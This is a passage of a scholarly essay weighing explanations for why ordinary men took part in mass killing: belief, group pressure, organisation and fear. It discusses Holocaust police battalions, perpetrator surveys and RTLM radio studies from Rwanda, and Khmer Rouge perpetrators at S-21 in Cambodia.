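Even an accurate figure for Party membership among the killers could be misread. Suppose Party members made up 20 percent of German men and 40 percent of the killers. A member would then have been about 2.7 times as likely as a non-member to become a killer, yet 60 percent of the killers would still have been non-members. The figures also would not explain the difference. Members may have been more willing to shoot when ordered to, or they may have been more likely to end up in organisations that received such orders. Testing these explanations would require comparing members and non-members who were present at the same shooting.

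Party membership is also a poor measure of antisemitism, since people joined for many reasons. According to Times Higher Education's *Bitter ideology united killers*, perpetrators from within Germany tended to come from regions next to lost, occupied or demilitarised territory, and most came from areas where very few Jews lived. Mann infers that their hatred grew partly from general bitterness about Germany's defeat. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and policemen were common among the perpetrators, while men from industry and agriculture were comparatively rare.

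Ambition could help explain the educated perpetrators. Gläßel and Scharpf, whose research DW reports, argue that many senior men in the *Einsatzgruppen* had little police experience and felt they had to prove themselves. But one of their examples, Ernst Biberstein, was also among the first pastors to join the Nazi Party, so ambition and belief are hard to separate even in one man's case.

Mann's findings are a problem for Browning because they suggest that a man's convictions had a good deal to do with whether he became a killer. They are at least as much of a problem for Goldhagen, because if nearly all Germans had already believed that the Jews had to be removed, a record of Nazi activity should have made little difference to who killed them.

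Research on other police battalions suggests how belief and group pressure may have worked together. In Frydel's summary, Ian Rich's study of Battalions 304 and 314 found that most of the men resembled ordinary citizens, but that a vanguard of young, ideologically committed junior officers had an outsized influence on what the units did. Edward Westermann, who studied Battalion 310, goes further and argues that the police deliberately turned their men into "ideological soldiers". Browning later accepted that a minority of believers had formed a crucial core in the killing. On this view, a reluctant man could face pressure from comrades even if most of them shared his doubts, as long as believers gave the orders and set the unit's norms.

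Battalion 101 consisted mainly of older reservists, so it should be a hard case for any explanation based on ideology. According to Kühl's *Ordinary Organizations* (2014), only about twenty of the roughly one hundred police battalions that served in occupied territory had this makeup. Younger men who had chosen a police career are more likely to have been believers. Yet Kühl thinks the findings about the different battalions largely agree.

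### Organisations that can do without a shared motive

The sociologist Kühl criticises both Goldhagen and Browning. He argues that Goldhagen assumes the killers' motives matched the purpose of the organisation they served, and that Browning lists plausible causes without working out how they relate.

Kühl's own answer begins with something organisations do all the time, which he calls the generalization of motives. An employee may work for the money, out of loyalty to colleagues or because he believes in the product, and his employer can rely on him in each case as long as he does his job. Similarly, a police battalion can get the same conduct from a man who hates Jews and a man who wants his comrades' respect, without anyone having to find out either man's motive.

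This helps to explain how Browning and Goldhagen could describe the men so differently from the same files. Kühl also offers another explanation for some of the conduct that Goldhagen attributes to hatred, arguing that brutality beyond what the orders required made it easier for the men to kill. In his account, the organisation could tolerate refusals because a man who pleaded weakness, illness or conscience did not disrupt the killing programme.

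In support, Kühl estimates that members of armies, police forces and other state organisations carried out more than 99 percent of the killings of Jews. Nearly all of them stopped killing once they left these organisations, and very few went on to shoot members of minorities on their own initiative. The percentage is partly guesswork, since Kühl infers it from the small number of known proceedings against people outside state service. The fact that the killers stopped is also weak evidence, because many left when Germany lost the war, after which a man who went on killing Jews would have faced an ordinary murder charge.

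The sex of the killers is better evidence that recruitment mattered. Kwiet estimates that the Nazis recruited some 500,000 men for shootings, gassings and other forms of killing, and fewer than 5,000 women as guards, torturers and occasional killers. German women had grown up in the same culture as German men, but whatever they believed about Jews, hardly any of them killed, because the state hardly ever put them in a position to do so. Goldhagen could accept this, since he claims only that most Germans were prepared to kill, but it means that belief did little to determine which Germans killed.

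Kühl also has to explain why the men treated this particular order as part of the job, since members of an organisation do not do everything it asks. Captain Hoffmann, for example, refused to sign a pledge not to steal. Kühl answers that antisemitic teaching made the killing of Jews look like a police duty, even to men who had paid little attention to the lessons. Each operation then made the next seem more lawful. Kühl therefore reintroduces antisemitism into the explanation, as something the men could take for granted without feeling strongly about it.

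### Ideology without conviction

In *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022), Leader Maynard builds a general theory on this possibility. He thinks scholars on both sides have relied on a "true believer model", in which ideology matters only if the killers are deeply committed to it. One side argues that the killers were deeply committed, while the other finds few who were and concludes that ideology was unimportant.

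In Leader Maynard's view, ideology can influence people in two ways. Some accept it, though often only half-heartedly or without ever having thought to question it. Others do not accept it, but their institutions and comrades expect them to act as if they did. These people may kill because of social pressure, but without the ideology we cannot explain why the pressure pushes them towards killing, and towards these victims.

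This keeps the sound part of Goldhagen's objection to the peer-pressure explanation, that comrades must favour something before they can press a man to do it, but drops his assumption that most of them must privately approve. It may be enough that their orders, training and conversations with each other all treat the killing as legitimate.

Leader Maynard also thinks that the most important ideas are less exotic than Goldhagen supposes. People justify mass killing with familiar ideas about security and war. They present civilians as dangerous or guilty of crimes, describe killing them as tough and dutiful, and insist that there is no alternative. Much of this was present at Józefów, in Trapp's speech and in the men's fear of looking like cowards, and none of it required the men to hate the people they were about to shoot.

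Leader Maynard's theory fits Battalion 101 well, but it would fit almost any set of killers, because believers, half-believers and unbelievers would all support it. It is easier to test on governments than on individuals. He predicts that leaders without hardline ideas will nearly always choose something less extreme in a crisis. He points out that other European empires had similar fears about their minorities during the First World War but did not set out to annihilate them, as the Ottoman Empire did with the Armenians. The Holocaust is not one of his four main cases.

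### What would settle the dispute

The best evidence would record what each man thought about Jews before his first massacre and what he then did. Evidence of his views would come from letters, diaries or conversations he believed to be private, and the record would have to cover men who refused as well as those who killed. If belief was sufficient, the convinced antisemites should have killed Jews regardless of who their officers and comrades were, apart from a few who could not stand the blood. If the situation mattered more, men with similar views should have behaved differently depending on their sergeant and who was watching.

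Historians may still be able to partly test the two explanations by comparing how often men refused in battalions that knew they did not have to kill and in battalions that did not. They could also check whether the way officers offered the choice affected how many men refused. Trapp asked his men to step forward in front of everybody. If he had let each man answer in private, Goldhagen would expect about as few refusals as there were, and Browning would expect many more. No commander is known to have offered the choice in private.

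Most of the remaining evidence can no longer be collected. DW notes that there is no comprehensive set of personnel data for Nazi Germany like the one Gläßel and Scharpf had for Argentina. The policemen are dead, so nobody can ask them what they thought of the people they shot.

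## Rwanda: did hatred come before the killing?

Goldhagen cited Rwanda in 1996 because he thought few people doubted that the Hutus who killed Tutsis there had wanted to do it. At that time, hardly any researchers had asked the killers themselves. When social scientists began to question them a few years later, most of the men talked about fear, orders and other Hutus rather than hatred. Our view of hatred's role in the killing now depends heavily on whether we believe them.

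Tutsis made up roughly a tenth of Rwanda's people. They spoke the same language as the Hutu majority, and many had married Hutus. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army led by Tutsi exiles, invaded from Uganda and began a civil war. A peace agreement in August 1993 failed to settle it. On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the plane of the Hutu president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Hutu hardliners then took over the state, killed their political rivals and set out to exterminate the Tutsis. Soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 people before the RPF won the war in July.

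In no other major genocide did so large a share of the population take part. Most Rwandan perpetrators were civilians, and many attacked people they had known for years, whereas the uniformed policemen of Battalion 101 shot strangers in a foreign country. In 2000 the new government's prisons held 109,499 people on genocide charges, so a researcher could draw a sample and question the killers himself within a decade. Browning had to rely on what prosecutors had asked twenty years after the events.

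### Straus's survey of 210 prisoners

Scott Straus, a political scientist who had covered the region as a journalist, spent more than seven months in Rwanda in 2002. *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?* (Straus 2004) describes how he chose the men he interviewed. He wanted prisoners who had already been sentenced, because those awaiting trial had more reason to lie. About 6,000 prisoners met that condition, and he kept only those who had pleaded guilty, since men who denied everything had been no help in his pilot interviews. He picked names at random wherever he could, because prison officials and powerful inmates otherwise tend to decide whom a foreign visitor meets.

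He interviewed 210 men in 15 prisons. In ten prisons he chose them with computer-generated random numbers. In four he took every other name on the list, and in the last he spoke to all six men who qualified. Each interview took place in a private office with a Rwandan assistant.

This procedure missed the worst killers. Many had fled to Congo and never come back, and others had died there or on their return. The main leaders were awaiting trial before a United Nations tribunal in Tanzania. Men who confessed were seldom the most committed killers, and none of those on Straus's lists had been a soldier on active duty during the genocide.

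Straus also aimed to count the perpetrators. Some Rwandan officials spoke of three million, which would have been every adult Hutu in the country, while other writers put the number in the tens of thousands. Straus counted anyone who joined an attack meant to kill or seriously injure a civilian, even if they struck nobody themselves, but left out people who only looted.

Straus started from the size of the attacking groups. Of the 210 prisoners, 166 could estimate how many people had been in their group and how many cellules, the smallest units of local government, its members came from. On average, a group included 22 people from each cellule represented in it. Straus judged that genocide had taken place in 133 of the country's 145 communes, or districts. With 44 cellules to a commune, that made 5,852 cellules. He then made two adjustments.

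| Step | Perpetrators |
|---|---|
| 22 people in each of 5,852 cellules | 128,744 |
| Raised to 30–35 people per cellule, because groups changed from day to day, plus 10,000 soldiers and militiamen | 185,560–214,820 |
| Lowered to 15–20 per cellule in 11 communes with few Tutsis or an early RPF victory | 178,300–207,560 |

Straus rounded the result to between 175,000 and 210,000 people. If nearly all of them were men, that was 14 to 17 percent of Hutu men aged 18 to 54. The weakest step is the increase from 22 to 30–35. It adds at least 46,000 people, and he based it only on his impression from fieldwork.

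His figure now looks low. Rwanda's community courts, known as *gacaca*, later prosecuted about 510,000 people for violent crimes during the genocide. Many of the accused may have been innocent, but Omar McDoom of the London School of Economics, who has also interviewed several hundred Rwandans, estimates that one in four Hutu men organised or committed violence. By any of these counts, most Hutu men took no part.

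The prisoners admitted to killing 0.7 people each on average. Straus used this figure to estimate who had done most of the killing. If 180,000 of 200,000 perpetrators were like the men in his sample, they would have killed only about a quarter of the 500,000 victims. The other 20,000, who were soldiers, militiamen and unusually zealous civilians, would have killed the rest, or nearly 19 people each. The exact numbers are illustrative, as Straus says, but a small minority very probably did most of the killing. The survey is therefore better evidence of why so many people joined in than of why so many died.

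### What the prisoners said

In *Studying Perpetrators* (2017), Straus recalls that he had expected to meet monsters with racist theories about the Tutsis. Instead he met peasants who resembled other Rwandan men in age, schooling, marriage and number of children. Most were in their thirties, and men in their teens and twenties were under-represented, according to the sociologist Martin Shaw's *Review of Straus, The Order of Genocide* (2007). This does not fit the usual picture of African wars fought by rootless youths. Shaw attributes the age pattern to local leaders recruiting household by household, much as they had always called people out for compulsory communal labour.

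The men told Straus that before the genocide they had thought of Tutsis as neighbours, relatives and sometimes mentors. The reasons they gave for taking part included threats from other Hutus, obedience, fear of the RPF, anger at the president's death, revenge, private quarrels, and the chance to loot or gain land. In *The Order of Genocide* (2006), Straus concludes that fear and intimidation among Hutus drove the violence, while ethnicity was more of a background condition.

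The leaders who started the violence in a community more often said they were responding to the war and the assassination, while those who joined later more often said they were afraid of what other Hutus would do to them if they refused. Their fear had some basis, because the killers also murdered Hutus who opposed the genocide or would not take part.

Only one man in the sample said he had attacked alone. Straus describes the usual sequence in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*. A core of local notables and violent young men went from house to house and through markets and bars, collecting other men for manhunts and roadblocks. A farmer who found such a band at his door had to decide on the spot whether to join, in front of armed people he would have to go on living with.

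But fear of the band at the door does not explain why its victims were Tutsis. When Straus pressed the prisoners on this, many answered that the Tutsi was the enemy and that this was the law. The hardliners had spread the idea that every Tutsi civilian belonged with the RPF. Straus considers this idea essential to the genocide, along with the war and a state that could reach into every village. A man could act on the idea without having hated his neighbours beforehand. Leader Maynard similarly suggests that people can follow an ideology they have never thought much about.

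### Neighbours, relatives and land

Straus could not say why one man killed and his neighbor did not, because he had interviewed only perpetrators. His university's ethics board had not allowed him to do systematic research on anyone else. He compared the prisoners with census data, which covered age and schooling but not attitudes toward Tutsis.

In *Who killed in Rwanda's genocide?*, McDoom (2013) compared perpetrators with non-perpetrators without relying on anyone's account of his motives. He mapped the homes of all 3,426 residents of one rural community and marked who had taken part, who had not and who had been a victim. A man was more likely to have taken part if a large share of his neighbours had, and also if a large share of his household had. In an interview with his university, *Social networks and close quarters* (2021), McDoom said that living within 300 metres of a killer raised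 the likelihood of taking part. Killers also had much larger social networks than other people, and somebody who lived alone at the top of a hill was far less likely to join in.

McDoom thinks that people who lived close together influenced one another. That is plausible, but relatives and neighbours also tend to share opinions, grievances and poverty, so they might have made the same choice independently. Recruitment could also produce the same clusters, because a band walking along a path would reach neighbouring houses on the same day. Participation was concentrated in certain places, which fits group pressure better than it fits a hatred spread evenly through the population, but the map cannot show whether neighbours influenced one another.

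The map was also only tentative evidence that pressure came from local authorities. But this community had stayed calm for nearly two weeks, and the killing began the day after Rwanda's new president visited the commune. Leaders may have been needed to start the violence there and neighbours to spread it.

McDoom points out that in some areas the violence began before the hardliners had control of the government, and even where local officials opposed it. He concludes that some of the pressure to kill came from below. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which frightened peasants did only what the state demanded, since some people in those places must have wanted to attack Tutsis.

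Lee Ann Fujii interviewed 82 people in prisons and in two rural communities. In *Killing Neighbors*, Fujii argues that neither ethnic hatred nor fear explains who joined the killing. Much of the recruiting happened through local ties, since it was harder to refuse a cousin or a friend than a stranger. Men who joined a group became more attached to it as they talked, gossiped, drank beer and worked together, just as they had before the genocide. Because people responded to whoever was in front of them, the same person could kill in one setting and rescue somebody in another.

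Fujii and Straus disagree less about fear than it might seem. The prisoners Straus interviewed said they had feared other Hutus, who in a village were usually people they knew, and a relative's threat can be hard to tell apart from a relative's request. But killing to avoid a beating was a better excuse than going along with friends, so prisoners who had gone along with friends had good reason to say they had been threatened.

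Poverty does not fully explain who took part. The economist Philip Verwimp (2005) compared households with and without participants and found that neither literacy nor how much land a family owned predicted participation. But people who rented land or worked as unskilled labourers were more likely to have joined, and so were those who let land out or hired labourers. Perhaps the tenants and labourers hoped to gain land, while the landlords and employers wanted to protect their property and position.

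The sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm used *gacaca* court records to compare communes, and her 2017 study found more killing where social control and cohesion were weaker. McDoom compared individuals rather than places, which may explain why his result seems to point the other way. A close-knit community may do more to prevent violence, while a person with many friends is more exposed to it once it starts. The Society Pages' *Why Ordinary People Kill*, which summarises Nyseth Brehm's work, adds that some people killed because their relatives or friends had already done so. Hutu women killed on a much smaller scale than men, according to the same piece, though they had heard the same things about Tutsis as their husbands and brothers.

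### Did hate radio create killers?

Radio-Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station that Hutu hardliners founded in 1993, is a good test of whether propaganda made people kill. It mixed popular music and gossip with attacks on Tutsis, whom it often called cockroaches. During the genocide it urged listeners to exterminate Tutsis and sometimes named people to be killed. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force, compared radio in Rwanda to the voice of God. The international tribunal later found two of the station's leading figures guilty of inciting genocide.

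Straus doubted that RTLM's broadcasts had set off the violence. If they had, killing should have started earliest in the areas the signal reached. He tried four assumptions about the station's range, and none matched the dates at which violence began. In the surviving transcripts, RTLM also became most inflammatory after the middle of May, when most of the victims were already dead. But only four of the 34 transcripts certainly come from the first month, so more extreme broadcasts from April may have been lost.

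He also asked the prisoners whether the radio had led them to take part. About 85 percent of those who answered said no, and none named it as his main reason. The 15 percent who said yes had committed more violence than the others and were more often leaders. Straus could not tell whether RTLM had made these men more violent or violent men had liked it. He concluded that the station had encouraged some hardliners and helped them coordinate, but that most men joined because somebody came and asked them to.

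*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) uses Rwanda's hilly terrain to separate the station's influence from its audience's tastes. FM signals travel in roughly straight lines, so a hilltop between the transmitter and a village can block the broadcast, while a village a few kilometres away receives it clearly. Which villages lose the signal is an accident of terrain, so they can serve as a comparison group.

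He calculated what share of each village's area could receive RTLM and compared this with the number of villagers whom the *gacaca* courts later prosecuted. The equation, slightly simplified, is

log(prosecutions) = β × (share of village with reception) + controls + commune effect

Because of the commune effect, he compared villages only with others in the same commune. The controls remove differences due to a village's altitude and its distance from the transmitter. The remaining variation in reception depends mostly on which hills happened to block the signal. His estimate of β for all violence was about 0.5, so a village with full reception had 62 to 69 percent more prosecutions than a similar village with none.

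Few villages had good reception, so the effect on the whole country was much smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes 51,000 perpetrators to the station, or about 10 percent of the total. RTLM accounts for 29 percent of prosecutions in the courts' most serious category, which he treats as militia violence, but only 6.5 percent of prosecutions for individual violence. Most of the effect on the militias came from broadcasts heard in other villages up to ten kilometres away, presumably because men who had heard them recruited others. As a check, he ran the same analysis for Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme state station, and found no effect.

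Gordon Danning objects that reception is a poor measure of listening. In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018), he notes that 34 percent of households owned a radio, while fewer than 20 percent of people had reception by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure. Rwandans listened in bars, at markets and in one another's houses, and many farmed on slopes where the signal was better than at home. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. Danning also found that adding reception data did not improve a model's predictions of which of two villages had more prosecutions. It was right about 64 percent of the time either way. Nyseth Brehm also found no link between RTLM coverage and the amount of killing across communes, although her earlier work had found that violence began sooner where coverage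 was better.

These objections weaken the estimate but don't refute it. If people in the radio shadows heard RTLM anyway, the measured difference between villages with and without reception would shrink, and the true effect would be larger than Yanagizawa-Drott's figure. A cause that accounts for a tenth of the violence may also add very little to a prediction when so much else varies from village to village. The more serious weakness is that a large share of the militia effect depends on spillovers between villages, which he could estimate only within wide limits. The station probably increased the killing, but the figure of 51,000 is too uncertain to carry much weight.

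The two studies disagree less than the argument about them suggests. Straus denied that RTLM was the main cause, and by Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate about 90 percent of the participation would have happened without it. *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (Good Authority, 2011), a comment on an early version of Yanagizawa-Drott's paper, adds that an average effect cannot disprove Straus's main point that the broadcasts mattered only because violence was already under way.

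An effect of radio also doesn't prove that the station taught people to hate. RTLM also told listeners that nobody would punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and that Hutus who refused counted as accomplices of the enemy. A man with no strong feelings about Tutsis could have responded to either message. Yanagizawa-Drott found that the broadcasts had less effect where more people had been to school, even though Rwandan schools had taught a history full of ethnic stereotypes. Perhaps this was because people who had been to school could read other news.

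His results cover only the effect of one station that had been on the air for less than a year. They do not show how decades of schooling, official identity categories and earlier violence had shaped people's views of Tutsis, in villages with or without reception.

### Whether to believe the prisoners

A man who has confessed to joining a massacre has good reason to say that he liked his Tutsi neighbours and was afraid of other Hutus. Straus knew this, and thought the prisoners had the most reason to distort what they said about their motives, their relations with Tutsis and their crimes, and little reason to lie about their age or the size of their group. His findings about hatred therefore rest on the least reliable answers, unlike his estimate of the number of perpetrators, which rests on some of the more reliable ones.

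The figure of 0.7 victims per man raises the same suspicion, because if some 200,000 people killed 500,000, they averaged 2.5 victims each. The gap may exist only because the sample missed those who killed the most, but some of the prisoners may also have underreported their victims.

Other interviewers have heard much the same. Charles Mironko, who spoke to about 100 confessed perpetrators, also describes ordinary civilians whom others had persuaded to join. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar interviewed former perpetrators in Rwanda and Cambodia, and many told her that they had simply followed orders. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the interviewees had the same reasons to excuse themselves, and more such interviews would not remove the bias. McDoom came to think that the prisoners were unrepresentative in any case. After talking to killers who were still at large,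 he divided perpetrators into extremists, opportunists and conformists, which resembles Browning's division of the policemen. The prison surveys had mostly missed the extremists.

Some of the testimony, however, is hard to dismiss as an excuse. Straus's prisoners admitted to greed, revenge and private grudges, which did not make them look better. One man told the journalist Jean Hatzfeld that killing was tiring and often disgusting but "more productive than raising crops". The prisoners might still have found hatred harder to admit than greed, especially to a foreigner, in a prison run by the government that had defeated them.

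Straus has become less sure that he understood the men. In *Studying Perpetrators* he writes that something in their stories "does not add up". He still finds their reasons for joining persuasive, but these men went out on several days and killed babies, old people and pregnant women, sometimes with great cruelty. Fear might explain why a man joined the first attack, but it does not obviously explain mutilation. What the prisoners had told him about their Tutsi neighbours did not fit the natural explanation, contempt for the victims. When he pressed them, some said that they had lost their minds or that the devil had seized them.

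He also warns that interviews with low-ranking killers cannot explain why a government chooses genocide, because these men responded to a policy that others had made. He regrets that researchers have reserved the word "perpetrator" for Hutus. RPF soldiers and some Tutsi civilians killed Hutu civilians in 1994, and RPF forces killed many more in Congo in the following years, but hardly anyone has interviewed those killers. Comparing them with Hutu perpetrators would be useful, because the two groups had grown up with different ideas about who the enemy was.

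### Pressure, belief and gradual change in Rwanda

Group pressure is the best explanation for why so many people took part. It fits what the prisoners said, and it also fits McDoom's map, which does not depend on their excuses. Shaw reads Straus's work as support for Browning over Goldhagen. But the pressure differed somewhat from the kind Browning describes. A policeman at Józefów who stepped out risked his comrades' contempt, whereas a Hutu farmer who refused might also have to fear for his life. Rwanda is therefore good evidence that circumstances can turn ordinary men into killers, but weaker evidence that the wish to fit in is enough. The threat cannot have been overwhelming everywhere, since most Hutu men stayed out of the killing and survived.

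The evidence counts against Goldhagen's explanation if it requires most of the killers to have hated Tutsis before April 1994, though that evidence consists largely of the killers' own word. McDoom's *Rwanda's Ordinary Killers* (2005), which draws on research in four communities and a survey of two prefectures, supports a more modest version. It argues that before ordinary Hutus would take part, they had to believe that Tutsis had oppressed Hutus in the past and that the RPF was fighting to bring this oppression back. The state's commitment then triggered the violence, and coercion, greed, habit, conformity and racism all helped it escalate. On this account, a Hutu could get on well with the Tutsi family next door and still accept, once war came, that Tutsis as a group were dangerous.

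Belief may also have mattered most among the small minority who did most of the killing, about whom least is known. Prisoners who said that radio had incited them were more violent than the others, and those who listened to RTLM tended to hold racist views of Tutsis. If that minority were committed extremists, Goldhagen's explanation could be wrong for most perpetrators but still account for most of the deaths.

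The gradual change Staub describes is easier to see in the country as a whole than in the individual men who killed. Rwanda went through massacres of Tutsis after the invasion of 1990, then more than three years of war and propaganda, and hardliners trained militias. Straus came to see the genocide more as an escalation that even its leaders may not have foreseen than as the execution of a finished plan. But most of the farmers who joined in had probably never attacked anyone before April 1994, and in many places they went from peace to extermination within days.

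Once they had started, killing could become habitual, and their contempt for the victims may have grown with the habit, as Staub would expect. The surveys cannot show whether it did, because a man who told Straus in 2002 that the Tutsi was the enemy could have thought so since 1990 or only since his first killing.

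## Cambodia: how far does fear of punishment explain the killing?

Most Hutu men in Rwanda stayed out of the killing and survived, though a farmer who refused to join might have feared for his life. Cambodians under the Khmer Rouge had more to fear, because the regime killed large numbers of its own members. If the threat of death can turn ordinary people into killers, we should expect to see that effect in Cambodia.

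The Khmer Rouge were communist rebels who won a five-year civil war against the government of General Lon Nol. They took the capital, Phnom Penh, on 17 April 1975 and drove two million people out of it. They began executing Lon Nol's officers and officials, and made the population work on collective farms for up to twelve hours a day. Vietnamese troops took Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979. In *The Complexity of Evil*, the conflict researcher Timothy Williams (2020) puts the deaths at between 1.7 and 2.2 million out of 7.9 million people. About half died by violence and the rest from hunger, overwork and disease. Ethnic minorities suffered worst, and almost all the Vietnamese in the country died, but many of the victims were Khmer like their killers. The regime described these Khmer victims as having Khmer bodies and Vietnamese heads.

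In September 1976 the party's leader, Pol Pot, announced that enemies were hiding inside the regime. Williams cites an estimate that over the following years more than half of the Khmer Rouge's cadres, the people who staffed its army and administration, died because somebody had linked them to a network of traitors. No German policeman is known to have died for refusing to shoot civilians, so Cambodia is a much better case for studying the effects of real danger.

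### The prison at S-21

S-21, a former school in Phnom Penh, was the regime's highest-security prison and dealt mainly with suspected traitors inside the party. The historian David Chandler, whose study Williams relies on, describes its task as protecting the party leadership. The staff did this by killing the prisoners and by rewriting their life stories to match whatever the leaders suspected.

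An arrest was enough to establish guilt. Interrogators tortured the prisoner until he confessed, usually to working for the CIA, and named the other members of his "string" of traitors. Each confession supplied new suspects and made the conspiracy look larger. One former interrogator told Williams that he could tell when prisoners were inventing answers to escape the pain, but that he and his colleagues had to torture anyone who did not confess.

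The staff divided up the work. A former guard commander, whom Williams calls Sokong, recalled that some grew rice for the prison while others guarded it or questioned prisoners. After the interrogations, his men drove prisoners in closed trucks to Choeung Ek, a killing site, where a group of about ten took them out of a building one by one and killed them. Sokong wrote down the names and checked that as many prisoners arrived as had left, and he was answerable for anyone missing.

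The Khmer Rouge preferred to recruit children, hoping they would be easier to indoctrinate. Former members told Williams that people without schooling and boys of fourteen to sixteen were the most willing to follow orders. Everyone had to attend self-study and criticism sessions, which borrowed from Buddhist practice and were supposed to deepen commitment to the revolution. In practice, people accused one another of disloyalty at these sessions, and an accusation could be fatal. A former S-21 guard said that the men in his group spied on each other and that he could not safely ask a colleague a question.

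Members called the authority above them *Ângkar*, "the Organisation", and said it had as many eyes as a pineapple. A militiaman used the word for his commune chief, and the commune chief for the district chief. Since *Ângkar* was always somebody higher up, nobody had to think of himself as the source of an order.

People in the same chain of command also feared their superiors. Him Huy, another S-21 guard, told researchers from the Documentation Center of Cambodia, an archive of the period, that he dreamed of his superior, Hor, screaming at him about mistakes. He thought of Hor "as a tiger" and said Hor was afraid of Duch, the head of the prison. They had good reason to be afraid, because in 1977 the regime began arresting S-21's own staff. That year, Hor made Sokong temporary deputy chief of a guard unit of a hundred. Three or four people from Sokong's group were among those arrested.

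### Revenge, honour and patrons

The anthropologist Alexander Hinton has tried to explain why killing made sense to the perpetrators. He argues that an ideology attracts followers only if it connects with ideas they already have. In Williams's summary of his work, one such idea was disproportionate revenge. A Cambodian who had lost face might repay the insult with something considerably worse, so that his enemy could not or dared not hit back. Khmer Rouge leaders encouraged poor villagers to take this kind of revenge on the "class enemies" who had oppressed them. Some of the former Khmer Rouge members whom Williams met remembered real grievances from the civil war, when Lon Nol's government had stopped food from reaching rebel-held areas.

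Honour also mattered. In Hinton's account, a Cambodian's face depends on how well others think he performs the role that goes with his position. The Khmer Rouge claimed to have abolished rank, but they put themselves at the top of a new order, with long-established peasants below them and people from the cities at the bottom. They also changed what earned respect, so that destroying an enemy became honourable. Hinton tells of a woman in the Khmer Rouge who arrested her husband for stealing food and said that she was killing the enemy, not her husband.

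Williams adds that Cambodians relied heavily on patrons, superiors who gave them protection and a living in return for loyalty. A person who disobeyed a patron could lose both. This made people wary of defying a superior even before the superior had the power to have them killed.

Hinton's work helps explain why the violence could seem justified and why it so often went beyond the original grievance. It is less useful for explaining who killed, because Cambodians who never hurt anybody had grown up with the same ideas about face and revenge. Williams therefore thinks many of these cultural ideas made killing easier but were not enough to cause it. Hinton also suggests that fear could lead to belief, because people who lived with extreme violence every day responded by committing themselves fully to the Khmer Rouge's ideology. If he is right, a man who killed with conviction in 1978 might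 have come to believe because he was afraid.

### Williams's interviews and his model

In 2014 and 2015, Williams interviewed 58 former members of the Khmer Rouge, all but three of them men, in ten provinces. A Cambodian historian translated. Most interviewees did not talk about their own violence, at least at first, so Williams asked why other people in their units had killed. They could answer this without losing face, but he often could not tell whether they were describing themselves.

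Williams found some of his interviewees through the Documentation Center. In an article on his fieldwork, he explains that the Center's interviews had mostly established where people had been and what posts they had held, while he wanted to know how they understood what they had done. He also read the 378 notebooks of former members that the Center had collected, most of them on subjects such as military tactics. His sample probably contains too few of the most violent people, who had more to hide and refused interviews more often.

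The former members mainly cited orders, and twelve said that anyone who disobeyed an order to kill would have died. Several quoted a Khmer Rouge saying that there was no gain in keeping a person and no loss in weeding him out. They seldom mentioned hatred. Williams says in the Phnom Penh Post's *Cambodia and the banality of evil* that very few of them had hated the regime's internal enemies or followed communist ideas with much enthusiasm.

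Williams's model sorts the causes of killing by the role each plays. A motivation is the impulse without which a particular person would not have taken part. It can come from the killer's own group, as with orders, threats or the wish for status; from his attitude to the victims, as with ideology or anger; or from self-interest, as with a promotion or a chance to loot. Facilitative factors make killing easier but give nobody a reason to do it. Williams puts dehumanisation here because most people have fewer scruples about killing an animal than a human being, but do not kill a cat merely because it is a cat. Contextual conditions, such as war and dictatorship, affect killers and non-killers alike.

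Williams does not claim that any one motivation always leads to killing. Fear of death would not have made anyone a killer without an order to kill. Combined with such an order and a regime able to enforce it, fear could be enough, and the other parts of that combination would not have led to the killing without fear. Another man might kill because of a different combination, such as ambition and a superior who promoted killers. Philosophers call this kind of cause an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

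Sokong's story shows how the sorting works. He had fought for the Khmer Rouge in the civil war, but had run home three times and gone through re-education twice for it. When Phnom Penh fell, he let an enemy general and the general's wife go instead of arresting them. In 1976 somebody told him he had a "problem" and took him to S-21, where he was put to work after a few days. He later beat five people to death at Choeung Ek with a metal bar, which he then handed back to the killing unit. He said his chiefs stood there and asked whether he could "cut off" his heart, and that they would have treated him as an enemy if he had not proved he could.

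| Level of the model | In Sokong's account |
|---|---|
| Motivation | The threat of death from his chiefs, and perhaps a wish to satisfy them |
| Facilitative factors | A division of labour in which he usually delivered prisoners and others killed them |
| Contextual conditions | A dictatorship that was purging its own ranks |

Sokong did not think the prisoners had really done anything wrong, though he allowed that some had made mistakes. Ideology is therefore an unlikely motivation in his case, and the model is useful for showing that a man can kill for a regime without accepting its reasons. But applying it to Sokong depends on what he chose to say. If he had offered to kill to impress his chiefs, he could have told Williams the same story. The model also lists so many motivations that almost any killer would fit at least one.

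### What Caspar heard in two countries

In 2023, the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar's team directly asked sixty former members of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia whether they had hurt anyone between 1975 and 1979 (*Listening to the Perpetrators of Genocide*, 2024). None said yes, although ten had been soldiers or had taken prisoners to the killing fields. All sixty had seen or heard of systematic murder.

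Forty of them explained why they had taken part in the regime, and all forty said they had followed orders. Most added that they would have risked their lives by disobeying. But Caspar had accepted people who had held any role at all, and the question was about serving the regime, not about killing. Their answers are good evidence of how frightened people were, but not of why anyone killed.

The Rwandan men she interviewed had been convicted and released, and they spoke far more openly. Of the 49 whose answers she analysed, 33 blamed the orders of a "bad government", but only ten said they had been forced. Two said they had killed Tutsis because of their race. The contrast with Cambodia may be because Cambodians really were in greater danger, but it could also be because the Rwandans had already confessed or been found guilty and had less left to protect.

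Fear of prosecution is unlikely to be the main reason for the Cambodians' silence. The tribunal for Khmer Rouge crimes tried only a handful of senior figures in sixteen years, and no ordinary guards or executioners. Yet the former Khmer Rouge members admitted less than the Rwandans, who had spent an average of nine years in prison. Caspar found that many had never told even their children what they had done. Her Cambodian colleagues kept assuring her that this or that person had held a low position and "just followed orders". People have little reason to go beyond an excuse that their whole society accepts.

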